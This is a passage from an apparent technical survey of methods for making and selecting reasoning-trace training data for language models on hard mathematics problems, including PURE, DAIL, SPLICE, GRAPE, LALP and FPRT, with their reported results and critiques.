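Instead of changing how a model writes answer-conditioned traces, a developer can try to discard the bad ones. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *HEAL*, do this with a filter called PURE. It looks for steps that are surprising in themselves and that suddenly make the answer obvious. For each step, it computes

suspicion ratio = perplexity of the step ÷ (surprisal of the known answer after the step + 0.01)

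The teacher model computes both probabilities without the answer in its prompt. An ordinary step might have a perplexity of 1.5 and leave the answer with a surprisal of 3 nats, which gives a ratio of about 0.5. A step that abruptly states the answer might have a perplexity of 6 and leave a surprisal of 0.05 nats, which gives a ratio of 100. PURE ignores the last two steps, because a solution normally states its answer there. It then scores each trace by its highest peak and discards the 20% with the highest scores.

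Once a valid derivation has reached the answer, the answer's surprisal stays near zero, so even a routine check with a perplexity of 1.5 can have a ratio of 150. Reasoning models often keep checking for much longer than two steps, so PURE may throw out some sound traces. PURE also gives a trace the same score for every student, because the probabilities come from the teacher.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge samples of 30 traces. It found invalid or shortcut reasoning in 17 of the 30 that PURE had rejected. Among traces written with the answer as a general hint, it found such reasoning in 5 before filtering and 2 after. Among repaired traces, where the hint came partway through, it found 8 before and 3 after. The before-and-after differences are small for samples of this size, but the rejected traces were clearly worse than the ones PURE kept.

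The filter was part of a method for getting training data from problems that the teacher, Qwen3-32B, rarely solved. For the hardest of 919 past AIME problems, the researchers took failed attempts and found the point in the first third of each where the teacher's uncertainty jumped most. They kept the text before that point and had the teacher continue with the answer in its prompt. The student, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained first on blind traces and in later stages on hinted and repaired ones.

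The model scored 54.0% on AIME 2024 with the full method and 42.1% without PURE. The scores were 40.4% and 36.5% on AIME 2025, and 90.6% and 88.5% on MATH-500. Zhang and colleagues didn't try discarding a random 20% of the traces, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of data quality from that of data quantity.

Even without PURE, the student did better than one that was trained only on blind traces from the same number of attempts and scored 34.2% on AIME 2024 and 34.8% on AIME 2025. Part of that advantage may come from training in stages. Still, hinted traces didn't do the kind of damage that Lee and colleagues found, and differences between the two set-ups could explain why. About 61% of the traces were blind, and the others covered problems on which the teacher usually failed, so the student had more to learn from them. The repaired traces also began with text that the teacher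 had written before it had the answer, so they were much less likely to open by stating it.

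## Expert solutions rewritten to fill in the skipped steps

When a model never solves a problem, a developer can also train it on an expert's solution. Expert solutions are usually correct, but they are expensive. In *Didactic to Constructive*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) estimate that one solution to a very hard problem could cost more than $1,000. Expert solutions are also hard for models to learn from. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct directly on expert solutions to 417 competition problems made it worse at new problems. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same kind of decline with a different set of expert solutions.

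Mendes and colleagues propose a remedy called Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL). The student model rewrites each expert solution to fill in the missing steps, then trains on its own version.

### What an expert leaves out

One of the geometry solutions in the training data relies on an angle, AOM, being acute, but does not prove it. This matters because an angle and its supplement have the same sine, so a solver who skips the check may pick the wrong one. A practised reader immediately sees why the angle is acute, but a model trained on the solution learns to assert the fact without proving it. The rewritten version includes the proof. Human solutions also leave out the search that led to them, including the kind of abandoned attempts and corrections that reasoning models rely on when they solve problems.

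*Mind the Gap* (2025) tested the effect of missing steps by deleting steps at random from a public set of worked solutions. It always kept the last step, so every version had the same final answers and filtering by answer could not separate them. It then trained Llama-3.1-8B on each version for 200 updates and tested it on GSM8K after every ten.

| Steps deleted per solution | Accuracy after 20 updates (%) | Best accuracy (%) |
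|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 70.5 |
| One | 38.7 | 66.6 |
| Two | 33.2 | 61.8 |
| Three | 25.8 | 48.4 |
| All but the last | 8.0 | 17.7 |

The random-deletion result is similar to the parity result, but the effect is milder and the model is pretrained. It probably overstates the harm caused by experts skipping steps, because experts leave out the steps they consider obvious, while random deletion also removes important ones.

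In the reverse experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to find and write missing steps, then used it to fill real gaps in NuminaMath-CoT, the public collection of short solutions. Training on the repaired collection instead of the original raised Llama's average on six mathematics tests from 43.9% to 49.7%, and that of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 52.9% to 56.3%. Inserting the added steps at random positions improved the Qwen model's average by only 0.6 points, so length alone does not explain the improvement. Filling gaps also helped with solutions that a 72-billion-parameter model had written and that had passed an answer filter, but only by 1.4 points.

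### How DAIL rewrites a solution

*Mind the Gap* used a separate model to fill the gaps and gave every student the same repaired text. DAIL instead has a frozen copy of the student rewrite the expert solution, which is included in its prompt. The prompt also includes instructions to use the expert's method as if it were the copy's own, derive every intermediate result from scratch, and never mention the reference solution. The copy's versions of the AIME solutions were about four times as long as the originals.

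This worked well enough for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. Qwen3-8B, which is one, kept citing the reference solution despite the instructions and checked its own work less. For Qwen3, Mendes and colleagues therefore used mixed-policy decoding, which builds the trace one token at a time:

1. The ordinary student, which sees only the problem and the trace so far, proposes a token.
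2. If the solution-aware copy gives that token a probability of at least 0.8, the token stays.
3. Otherwise the solution-aware copy samples a token of its own.

Suppose the solution-aware copy gives "So" a probability of 0.85 and "According", the start of a reference to the expert solution, 0.15. The student gives "So" 0.9. Sampling from the solution-aware copy alone would produce "According" 15% of the time. Mixed-policy decoding rejects the student's proposal 10% of the time and samples from the solution-aware copy only then, so "According" appears 1.5% of the time. But if the solution-aware copy gives "So" 0.7 and "According" 0.3, no proposal can reach the threshold, and "According" still appears 30% of the time.

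At a threshold of 0.8, the procedure never adds a token that the solution-aware copy was unlikely to write. It only makes that copy's less likely tokens rarer where its most likely token is also likely under the student. This is a smaller change than the stated aim of preserving the student's natural reasoning suggests. It still helped Qwen3, but Qwen2.5 did slightly better without it.

Mendes and colleagues also cut the Qwen3 traces off after 256 tokens, because full traces can run to tens of thousands. 256 tokens are enough to outline a plan but not to fill in most of the steps of an olympiad proof, so the Qwen3 results are weaker evidence about skipped steps than the Qwen2.5 results.

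### Steering away from shortcuts

Some of the rewritten traces contain rationalisation because the model writing them can see the solution. In one trace, the model derived a value with an irrational part, ignored that part, and still reached the right answer. DAIL also replaces the ordinary training loss to keep the student from learning such shortcuts.

The new loss uses a second frozen copy of the student. Its prompt contains the final answer and a list of numbers taken from the expert solution, but none of the reasoning between them. (For proofs, there is no answer, and the list also includes short expressions such as n + 1.) This results-only copy tends to jump from one number to the next, which is the habit the student should avoid. At each position in the rewritten trace, the loss compares the three models' probabilities for the next token:

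loss = sum over positions of [KL(student ‖ solution-aware copy) − γ × KL(student ‖ results-only copy)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and γ is 0.1. The first term pulls the student toward the solution-aware copy's predictions, and the second pushes it away from the results-only copy's. Setting the derivative to zero shows where the two forces balance. The student's ideal probability for a token is proportional to

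(solution-aware probability)^1.11 ÷ (results-only probability)^0.11

If the solution-aware copy gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the results-only copy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the student's target for the first token is 0.44 instead of 0.50. The correction at each token is small, but a trace contains thousands of tokens.

### One attempt and 128 attempts

The 417 problems came from AIME exams between 1985 and 2023, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed each of them 32 times. The solutions came from an online community of competition solvers. For Qwen3-8B, Mendes and colleagues used 669 olympiad proofs by Evan Chen, a coach of the United States team. A filter that checks final answers could not have selected these, since a proof has no final answer.

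The table gives pass@k for Qwen2.5, in percent. The reinforcement learning baseline trained on the same 417 problems with a reward for correct answers.

| Test | Training | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench (400 problems) | None | 6.8 | 18.3 | 33.5 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 7.7 | 18.6 | 32.8 |
| | DAIL | 6.4 | 20.3 | 37.8 |
| BeyondAIME (100 problems) | None | 4.1 | 12.1 | 41.0 |
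| | Reinforcement learning | 4.2 | 13.2 | 40.0 |
| | DAIL | 4.3 | 15.5 | 46.0 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (60 problems) | None | 9.8 | 24.4 | 51.7 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 9.0 | 22.6 | 53.3 |
| | DAIL | 8.8 | 25.2 | 63.3 |

DAIL raised scores by 4 to 12 percentage points when the model had 128 attempts at each problem, but it made almost no difference with one attempt, where the score fell slightly on two of the three tests. On AIME, the DAIL student solved more problems at least once but got fewer attempts right overall. Out of 7,680 attempts, it got about 680 right, spread over 38 problems, while the untrained model got about 750 right, spread over 31.

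A higher pass@128 is useful if something can pick out the right attempt, or if reinforcement learning follows and needs occasional successes to reward. It helps little when someone asks a question only once. More varied answers can also raise pass@128 without better reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses would include the right one about 12% of the time. BeyondAIME answers aren't limited to that range, and DAIL solved five more problems there.

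Reinforcement learning on more than 40,000 other problems had the opposite effect, raising single-attempt scores by 1 to 2 points and lowering pass@128 by 6 to 14 points.

Qwen2.5 scored lower than it had untrained both when it was trained directly on the expert solutions and when it was trained on traces that the student wrote with only the numerical answer as a hint (Zelikman and colleagues' rationalisation). Mendes and colleagues conclude that on problems this hard, the student needs the expert's method and not just the answer. But training on the hinted traces used the ordinary loss, so DAIL's different loss may account for part of its advantage.

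After training on the proofs, Qwen3-8B needed only a quarter to half as many tokens to match its earlier performance. The largest gains came under tight token limits. Ordinary distillation from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with equally long training examples, did about as well. With a limit of 512 tokens, pass@128 was 18% for DAIL and 15% for distillation. With a limit of 4,096, it was 49% for DAIL and 55% for distillation. DAIL has the advantage of not needing the larger model.

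### Why imitating the rewritten traces fell short

Rewriting the solutions was not enough by itself. With the ordinary loss, students trained on the expert solutions or on the rewritten traces scored highest on the 417 training problems but did worse than the DAIL student on new ones. Mendes and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary training teaches the shortcuts in the traces. Their explanation fits how the loss works, because a forced jump to a known result is improbable for a student that can't see the solution, and the ordinary loss trains the student strongly on improbable tokens.

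Memorisation could produce the same pattern. The student trained on a few hundred traces five times, and the ordinary loss rewards it for reproducing their exact words. The DAIL loss trains it to match a range of plausible next tokens, which makes memorising a text harder even without the second term. One ablation measures what the second term adds. On BeyondAIME, pass@128 was 41% before training, 44% with the first term alone and 46% with both. Each percentage point is one problem, so the gain from the second term is only two problems, which is thin evidence that the results-only copy helps. However, a student trained to match that copy dropped to 38%, which suggests that the copy's habits are bad.

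The first term helped Qwen2.5, even though accuracy fell when Kim, Luo and colleagues trained a reasoning model to match its own solution-guided predictions. The results may differ because Qwen2.5 is an ordinary instruction-tuned model. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur and colleagues (2026) report that this kind of training helps such models but lowers the accuracy of models already trained for long reasoning by up to 17%.

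A student that rewrites solutions for itself also has to be good enough to fill the gaps. DAIL did not help Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is much weaker at mathematics. The model's pass@128 on BeyondAIME stayed at 24%, and its single-attempt score fell from 0.64% to 0.47%. A Llama model of the same size that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces did improve. Smaller reasoning models improved modestly.

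### Rewriting individual steps

For weaker students, a stronger model can do the rewriting, using the student's probabilities to decide which steps need it. In *Learning What to Learn*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this with students of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, on GSM8K problems that the student solved less than a quarter of the time. The solutions came from Qwen-Plus, a larger model, so the skipped steps were a model's rather than a human expert's.

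Each step gets three scores. A judge model rates its importance, by how much the solution suffers without it, and its jumpiness, by how abruptly it follows from the earlier steps. The third score is difficulty, the step's average surprisal per token under the student. A step counts as difficult if this exceeds the average for such solutions, 0.99 nats for one student and 1.26 for the other. The scores determine what happens to the step:

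| Step | Action |
|---|---|
| Unimportant, and jumpy or difficult | Drop it |
| Unimportant, otherwise | Shorten it |
| Important, smooth and familiar | Keep it |
| Important and jumpy | Add the missing reasoning |
| Important and smooth, but difficult | Rewrite it, and add a separate exercise on that step |

In the published example, Carla drinks w ounces of water and 3w − 6 ounces of soda, 54 ounces in all. The opening step, which defines w and sets up the equations, has a surprisal of 1.41 nats and counts as difficult. Some of that surprisal probably comes from the wording, since there are many ways to introduce a variable. The step that simplifies the equation to 4w − 6 = 54 has a surprisal of 0.87 nats, and the method keeps it. The method removes the final check of the answer as unimportant.

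The "rewritten" steps in this example are word for word the same as before, so they are no more familiar to the student. The method instead adds exercises in which the student must produce each difficult step from the question and the steps before it. The full solution already trains the student to make these predictions, so the exercises mainly give the difficult steps extra weight.

The immediate benefit was small. After fine-tuning, the smaller student averaged 42.9% over five tests with adjusted solutions and 42.1% with the originals, while the larger averaged 39.7% and 38.0%. After two rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the gaps had grown to 5.7 points for the smaller student and 8.4 for the larger. These are single-answer scores, so the gains do not depend on many attempts.

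Some of the other results make the larger gaps hard to trust. Leaving out only the action that adds missing reasoning, one of the less common actions, eliminated the smaller student's entire gain. A third round of training lowered that student's average from 49.7% to 42.7%. Swings this large suggest that results vary a good deal from run to run.

### Repairing an attempt where it stalls

A developer can also start from a failed attempt and use the expert solution only to repair it. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compare its failed attempt with a reference solution, find its first mistake and write one replacement step. They tested this on 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times each. Given 32 more tries per problem, the model solved 29 problems when it continued from its own mistake, 80 when it continued from the replacement, and 47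 when it had written the replacement without seeing the reference. The student then trains on its attempt up to the mistake, followed by the replacement, so nearly all of the text is its own. Mendes and colleagues object that on the hardest problems a student may not produce even a partly correct attempt to repair.

*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) instead repairs a stronger teacher's attempts. Its method, SPLICE, uses three models. The teacher, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model, writes the traces without seeing a solution. The tutor, Gemini 2.5 Pro with help from cheaper Gemini models, has the reference solution and checks the teacher's work. The student is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

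If the tutor rejects the teacher's solution, it finds the last paragraph of the trace that made progress, and the program deletes everything after that paragraph. The tutor then adds a hint about the next unproved step, in the teacher's style, and the teacher continues from there. The first hint just names the next goal. If the teacher is still stuck, the hints become more specific, up to carrying out that step, and they become vaguer again once the teacher makes progress. The teacher often failed to follow the hints, so the program blocks words such as "wait" and "but" for 200 tokens after each hint.

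The tutor accepted traces for 2,130 of 2,500 competition problems, 1,362 of them with at least one hint. The table compares students trained on different sets. It shows their AIME accuracy over 90 problems and their proof scores, from 0 to 7, over 1,440 attempts.

| Training set | Traces | AIME (%) | Mean proof score | Proofs scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unaided traces | 2,500 | 60.6 | 0.97 | 20 |
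| Correct unaided traces | 768 | 59.9 | 1.04 | 29 |
| All accepted SPLICE traces | 2,130 | 61.5 | 1.21 | 25 |
| SPLICE, damaged traces removed | 2,009 | 64.4 | 1.15 | 41 |
| SPLICE, excessive hints also removed | 1,790 | 64.2 | 1.14 | 45 |

All of these scores are from single attempts. On AIME, SPLICE without the damaged traces beat the full unaided set by 3.9 points (95% interval 1.0 to 6.9). On proofs, it beat the correct unaided traces by 0.11 points, which could be chance. The comparison leaves out the student's scores before training, so it ranks the training sets but doesn't show how much the student learned from any of them.

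The first two rows directly test the effect of keeping only correct traces. Discarding the 1,732 failures changed little, although the smaller set may also have hurt the student. The hints let Mahdavi and colleagues keep a trace for most of those problems. Some traces that passed the check were still poor training data. The tutor had accepted all of the damaged traces, most of which a model had shortened to fit a length limit. After these traces, about 6% of the set, were removed, the student's AIME score rose three points, though part of that rise may be chance.

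SPLICE is also evidence against choosing traces by average familiarity. Traces with hints were less familiar to the teacher's base model, with a median surprisal of 0.38 nats per token, compared with 0.25 for unaided traces. The hints made up about 4% of the training tokens but a fifth to a quarter of the student's initial loss. The tutor had access to the solution when writing them, so they depend on information that the student won't have. But a hint appears after the work that leads up to it, unlike an answer stated in the opening lines, and the teacher still has to derive what follows.

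Student models trained with hints began to write similar passages, in 30.5% of proof attempts for the set without damaged traces. Their uncertainty about the next token rose just after these passages, which may reflect several possible ways to continue. The passages may not be what raised the students' scores. On the same problem, attempts with them scored only 0.16 points higher than attempts without them, and Mahdavi and colleagues have not yet tried training with the hints excluded from the loss.

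### Beyond mathematics

Mendes and colleagues tested whether DAIL's training on mathematics carried over to the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Qwen2.5's single-attempt score rose from 34.1% to 35.1%, or about two questions. Qwen3's rose by less than a point with limits of 512 to 2,048 tokens and fell from 55.1% to 54.7% with 4,096. Its pass@128 rose by 1 to 3 points, but that means little on a test with four options per question, where 128 random guesses would almost always include the right one. The results show little more than that the training did no serious harm to the models' performance on science questions.

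DAIL did better on puzzles when the student trained on the same kind of puzzle. On small mazes, DAIL raised Qwen2.5's single-attempt score from 13.5% to 20.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 43.5%. On a puzzle about rot spreading through a grid of oranges, DAIL raised the score from 5.0% to 10.5%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 14.1%. On a test of using software tools, DAIL raised Qwen3-8B's score from 57.7% to 58.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 64.5%. DAIL had a higher pass@128 than reinforcement learning in all three cases. On difficult health questions, where there is no automatic check for reinforcement learning to use, DAIL did not change the overall score.

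The benefit of filling in steps seems to transfer somewhat better to logic. After training on the repaired mathematics solutions from *Mind the Gap*, the Llama student model gained an average of 3.0 points across five logical reasoning tests. The Qwen student gained an average of 1.0 point, although it lost 3 points on one of the tests.

Web agents, which carry out tasks in a browser, have the same difficulty learning from reasoning written by others. *Weasel* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a reasoning model on expert traces from another source can make it worse. To fix this, it keeps the expert's actions and has the student model write new reasoning for each one. Because the student sees the expert's action first, it may justify that action instead of working out what to do.

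## Choosing among correct solutions by how likely the student finds each step

Rewriting a solution takes extra computing for every problem, and the rewriting model may add its own shortcuts. When a problem already has several correct solutions, a developer can instead pick the one that best suits the student. Problems often have several because public data sets reuse each other's problems with different solutions, and a teacher model can write as many solutions as the developer will pay for. An answer filter accepts every correct solution, so the developer needs another rule for choosing among them.

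### Scoring the whole trace

*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) proposed training the student on the solution to which it already assigns the highest probability. Its method, GRAPE, runs the untrained student once over each candidate and sums the log-probabilities of the tokens. Later researchers who tested GRAPE divided this sum by the number of tokens, which gives a whole-trace score that is highest for the trace with the lowest average surprisal. Without the division, the score would mostly favour shorter solutions, since at 0.5 nats per token a 200-token solution has a total surprisal of 100 nats and a 400-token solution has 200.

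GRAPE is based on the idea that a model gets its general abilities from pretraining on a vast amount of text, and that a small set of unfamiliar examples can damage those abilities. Zhang, Dai and Peng also decided against training the student on its own output, which they expected to reinforce its biases and teach it little. As a compromise, GRAPE uses the student's probabilities to choose among solutions written by other models.

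In the controlled experiment, six models with up to 405 billion parameters wrote solutions to about 80,000 problems in mathematics, programming and logic. A filter removed those with wrong answers before GRAPE selected from the rest. The table gives the average of nine scores, in percent, for two of the four students.

| Training data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original data set | 32.7 | 36.8 |
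| Solutions by the 405-billion model | 32.7 | 38.8 |
| Three times as many solutions, picked at random | 32.7 | 31.7 |
| Solutions picked by GRAPE | 36.3 | 41.5 |

Across the four students, GRAPE beat training on the largest teacher's solutions by up to 13.8 points and training on the tripled data set by up to 17.3 points. Every solution in these comparisons had passed an answer check, so differences in answer correctness cannot explain the gains.

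The comparison doesn't include a random selection the same size as GRAPE's. The tripled set is a poor substitute because it may have caused separate problems. Llama's average score dropped from 36.8 to 31.7, and more than two fifths of that drop came from its score on MATH problems solved by writing a program, which fell from 31.0 to 11.2. When Llama reasoned in words about the same problems, its score fell only from 29.7 to 25.5. This suggests a problem with the program format more than with the mathematics.

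### Where the whole-trace score breaks down

GRAPE's solutions were fairly short. *The Signal is in the Steps* (Just, Ko and Jia, 2025) tested the same score on reasoning traces of more than 12,000 tokens, again using only traces with correct answers.

The score worked as long as all the solutions came from one teacher. Just and colleagues had QwQ-32B write 16 solutions to each of 8,890 MATH problems, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student on the solutions it found most likely, middling or least likely. Across seven mathematics tests, the student averaged 38.2% after training on the most likely solutions, 34.9% on the middling ones and 32.0% on the least likely. It had averaged 35.3% before training, so only the most likely solutions improved it. The order was the same with two other teachers.

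The score failed for comparing teachers. Students with 7 and 32 billion parameters both assigned higher likelihood to Qwen3-32B's traces than to those of QwQ-32B or DeepSeek-R1, but both students performed worst after training on Qwen3-32B's traces.

Just and colleagues offer several explanations. One is that wording can swamp reasoning in a long trace. Take two traces of m tokens each, of which N carry the reasoning. Suppose the first trace has smoother wording, which makes each of its other tokens at least δ nats less surprising, but its reasoning tokens are up to Δ nats more surprising. It is certain to get the better score whenever

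(m − N) × δ > N × Δ

As an invented example, suppose a trace has 50 reasoning tokens that are each 3 nats harder for the student to predict, but its wording gives it an advantage of 0.02 nats on each remaining token. The wording outweighs the reasoning if the trace is longer than 7,550 tokens. The effect is weaker in short solutions, and it mostly disappears when all the traces come from one teacher, because their style is similar.

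Another explanation is that repetition makes a trace easier for the student to predict. In one trace, the writer calculates that (2457 − 1)/2 is 1228. The student gives the first digit of the result a probability of 71%, but 99.99% when the number appears again, because it can copy the earlier text. Phrases show the same effect, with the probability of "come" in "divisors come in pairs" rising from 27% at the first use to 51% at the second. A repetitive trace can therefore have a high average probability even if its reasoning is no easier.

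Just and colleagues also argue that students learn individual steps and recombine them, so the likelihood of a whole solution is the wrong thing to measure. They converted solutions and steps into vectors, with similar texts getting similar vectors, and found the nearest match for each in the training data. For problems from AIME 2025, the average similarity was 0.76 for whole solutions and 0.94 for single steps. This is weak evidence because steps are short and often formulaic ("By the triangle inequality…"), and each trace contains a hundred or more, so a step would have closer matches than a whole solution regardless of how the student learned.

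### Scoring each step with little context

Their own score hides most of the earlier text from the student. It gives each step the average log-probability of its tokens when the student sees only the problem, the last few steps and the part of the step already written. It then averages over the steps:

local score = average over steps of [average over the step's tokens of ln p(token | problem, previous k steps, step so far)]

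In the main experiments, each step was a sentence and k was 4. Just and colleagues first called this score Local Naturalness, but had renamed it Local Average Log Probability (LALP) by the time the machine-learning conference ICML accepted *The Signal is in the Steps* in 2026.

An invented example shows how the two scores can disagree. Two traces correctly add the odd numbers from 1 to 99. Trace A counts 50 numbers, introduces the rule that the first n odd numbers add up to n², which gives 2,500, and then repeats its count almost word for word before giving the answer. Trace B pairs 1 with 99, 3 with 97 and so on, counts 25 pairs, and multiplies 25 by 100. Suppose the student's average surprisal per token in each step is as follows, with only one previous step in context for the local column.

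| Step | Tokens | With all earlier text | With one previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: counts the numbers | 20 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A2: states and uses n² | 20 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| A3: repeats the count | 60 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| B1: forms the pairs | 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B2: counts the pairs | 20 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B3: multiplies | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The whole-trace average for A is (20 × 0.8 + 20 × 1.2 + 60 × 0.1) ÷ 100, or 0.46 nats, and for B it is 0.60, so GRAPE picks A. The local average for A is (0.8 + 1.2 + 0.7) ÷ 3, or 0.90, and for B it is still 0.60, so LALP picks B. Two changes contribute to the reversal. Counting each step equally raises A from 0.46 to 0.70, because the long repetition's share of the average falls from 60% to one third. Hiding the first step then raises A from 0.70 to 0.90, because the student can no longer copy from it.

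Hiding earlier text can also make a valid step look unlikely. If a trace proves a result early on and uses it fifty steps later, the student can't see the proof when it scores the later step. Just and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind their score leaves out such long-range dependencies. LALP is slower too, since the student has to score every step separately, and long traces have roughly 100 to 300 steps.

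### Picking a teacher, then picking traces

Researchers can use the score to choose a teacher before training any students. Just and colleagues had each of the three teachers solve the 817 problems of LIMO, a small public set of hard mathematics problems, and trained a separate copy of each student on each teacher's traces. The table gives the students' accuracy over the seven tests, in percent, and the average surprisal of the traces before training, in nats.

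| Student | Teacher | Accuracy | Whole-trace surprisal | Local surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | QwQ-32B | 41.7 | 0.743 | 0.241 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 39.9 | 0.796 | 0.264 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-32B | 36.5 | 0.697 | 0.279 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 71.9 | 0.888 | 0.218 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 65.9 | 0.895 | 0.241 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B | 63.7 | 0.800 | 0.257 |

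Local surprisal ranks the teachers correctly for both students, and a sample of 200 problems was enough to find that ranking. But with only three teachers, a random ranking would be correct one time in six. The two students also come from the same model family, so they hardly count as separate tests.

The more informative experiment varied how many of the preceding steps the student could see. The ranking stayed correct when the student could see up to 25% of them. As the window grew to 50% and beyond, the ranking turned into the whole-trace ranking, with Qwen3-32B on top. The score weighted every step equally throughout, so the limit on context must be what corrects the ranking.

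The reason limiting the context helps is less clear. In the table, local surprisal is only about a third of whole-trace surprisal, whereas if copying were the main problem, hiding the earlier text should make traces more surprising, as in the invented example. Just and colleagues suggest that students judge very long texts poorly. If that is the reason, the short window helps by keeping the text to a length the student can handle, and a student that handles long texts better might not need it.

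The other use is to choose a trace for each problem from all three teachers' solutions.

| Trace chosen for each problem | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 35.3 | 44.5 |
| Random | 40.7 | 65.1 |
| Highest whole-trace score | 41.2 | 63.2 |
| Lowest local score | 39.9 | 62.3 |
| Highest local score | 44.0 | 72.6 |

The 32-billion-parameter student scored 9.4 points higher with local selection than with whole-trace selection. Local selection also beat random selection among correct traces, which is what an answer filter alone would give, by 7.5 points for the larger student and 3.3 for the smaller one.

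Whole-trace selection did badly partly because it took few traces from the best teacher, QwQ-32B. In the two published breakdowns, only 7% and 9% of its traces came from QwQ-32B, compared with 36% and 45% for local selection. Using QwQ-32B for every problem would have given the larger student 71.9%, less than a point below local selection. The developer could therefore have got most of the benefit by choosing the right teacher, although the smaller student gained a further 2.3 points from mixing traces from different teachers.

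More than three quarters of the 9.4-point gain also comes from three of the seven tests, which have only 30 or 40 problems each. On the four larger tests, the average gain was 3.7 points. Just and colleagues repeated the evaluation with eight sampled answers per problem and got 72.7% against 64.7%, so lucky answers don't explain the difference. But this doesn't show how much the result would change if they trained the student again.

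The 32-billion-parameter student, trained only on mathematics, also scored 70.2% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond with local selection and 61.1% with whole-trace selection. For programming, it trained on 5,000 other problems. With local selection, it scored 63.3% on medium problems from LiveCodeBench and 26.1% on hard ones, compared with 58.8% and 23.2% with whole-trace selection. On easy problems, both students did worse than before training.

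### The first word of a step

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, found that both scores favour traces with long steps, regardless of how learnable the traces are. The first token of a step is usually hard to predict, because a solution can continue in many directions at that point. A long step has many easy tokens after the first, which lower its average surprisal. In one of their examples, the eight-token step "But again, only some cases are covered." has a surprisal of 6.69 nats on its first token and an average of 2.15 nats per token. A 67-token step that also begins with "But again" averages 0.41.

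One remedy is to leave the first token of every step out of the average. This removes only part of the effect, because the remaining seven tokens of the short step still average 1.5 nats. The other remedy uses linear regression to estimate how much the share of step-opening tokens affects the score, and subtracts that part. In the paper's data, shortening steps from 20 tokens to 10 lowers a trace's score by about 0.034 nats per token, which can be enough to change a close ranking.

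Wang and colleagues had four teachers write 20 traces for each of 800 problems and selected five per problem. The table gives the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on three mathematics competitions and MATH-500.

| Traces selected | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Highest whole-trace score | 31.3 |
| Highest local score | 36.4 |
| Highest score without first tokens | 43.6 |
| Highest regression-corrected score | 46.3 |
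| Lowest regression-corrected score | 43.7 |

Local selection beat whole-trace selection here too, which supports the finding of Just and colleagues. Surprisingly, selecting the traces that the student found *least* likely by the corrected score (last row) worked much better than selecting the most likely ones by either older score. The least likely traces also beat local selection for the other three students, on all four tests. Preferring likely traces within the corrected score added only 2 to 5 points, so most of the improvement came from removing the bias. Wang and colleagues attribute the older scores' poor results to the fact that selecting by them took too many traces from one teacher, which fits the earlier result that whole-trace selection rarely chose QwQ-32B.

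The paper's main comparison doesn't include random selection as a baseline, so it doesn't show whether the older scores did better or worse than chance. The candidate traces could also have wrong answers, so the comparison is a less direct test of how to choose among correct ones.

### Correcting the student where it goes wrong

The scores described so far treat every step of a trace alike. Zhu and colleagues instead score only the part where the student has to depart from its own mistake. In their method, Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection (FPRT), they first identify how the student fails.

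The student attempts each problem five times. FPRT ignores problems the student solves every time and sorts the rest by the share of attempts that are wrong and the share of wrong attempts that give the most common wrong answer.

| Type of error | Wrong attempts | Most common wrong answer | Instruction to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | At least 60% | At least 80% of wrong attempts | Attack the misconception from several angles |
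| Inconsistent | At least 60% | Under 80% of wrong attempts | Supply a structured method |
| Sporadic | Under 60% | Any share | Keep the student's work and repair the slip |

Suppose the right answer is 10. If the student answers 12, 12, 12, 12 and 15, its error is stubborn. If it answers 12, 9, 15, 10 and 12, its error is inconsistent, because only two of its four wrong answers are 12.

The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, then receives one wrong attempt and writes five different corrections. Each has a short reflection on what went wrong, the correct beginning of the student's attempt, copied word for word, and a continuation from there to the right answer. An answer filter removes corrections that end wrongly. From those that remain, FPRT picks the one whose continuation starts in the way the student finds most likely:

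reachability score = average of ln p(token | problem, copied beginning, continuation so far), over the first eight sentences of the continuation

FPRT shows the student all of the corrected solution so far but scores only the first eight sentences, whereas LALP scores every step but limits how much earlier text the student can see. FPRT leaves out later steps because they follow from text that is already correct and are easy to predict in almost any correction. In 200 examples, the student's average surprisal was 0.85 nats per token overall, but it jumped to about 3.5 where the continuation began and returned to normal within about 25 tokens.

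### Random and selected traces from one correct pool

Zhu and colleagues ran the most direct test of the answer filter among these experiments. They trained two copies of the student on the same problems, using the same pool of correct corrections. For each problem, one copy trained on a correction picked at random, and the other trained on the correction with the highest reachability score. The teacher, the number of examples and the training settings were also the same, so only the choice among correct traces differed. A third copy trained on correct solutions that the teacher had written from the question alone.

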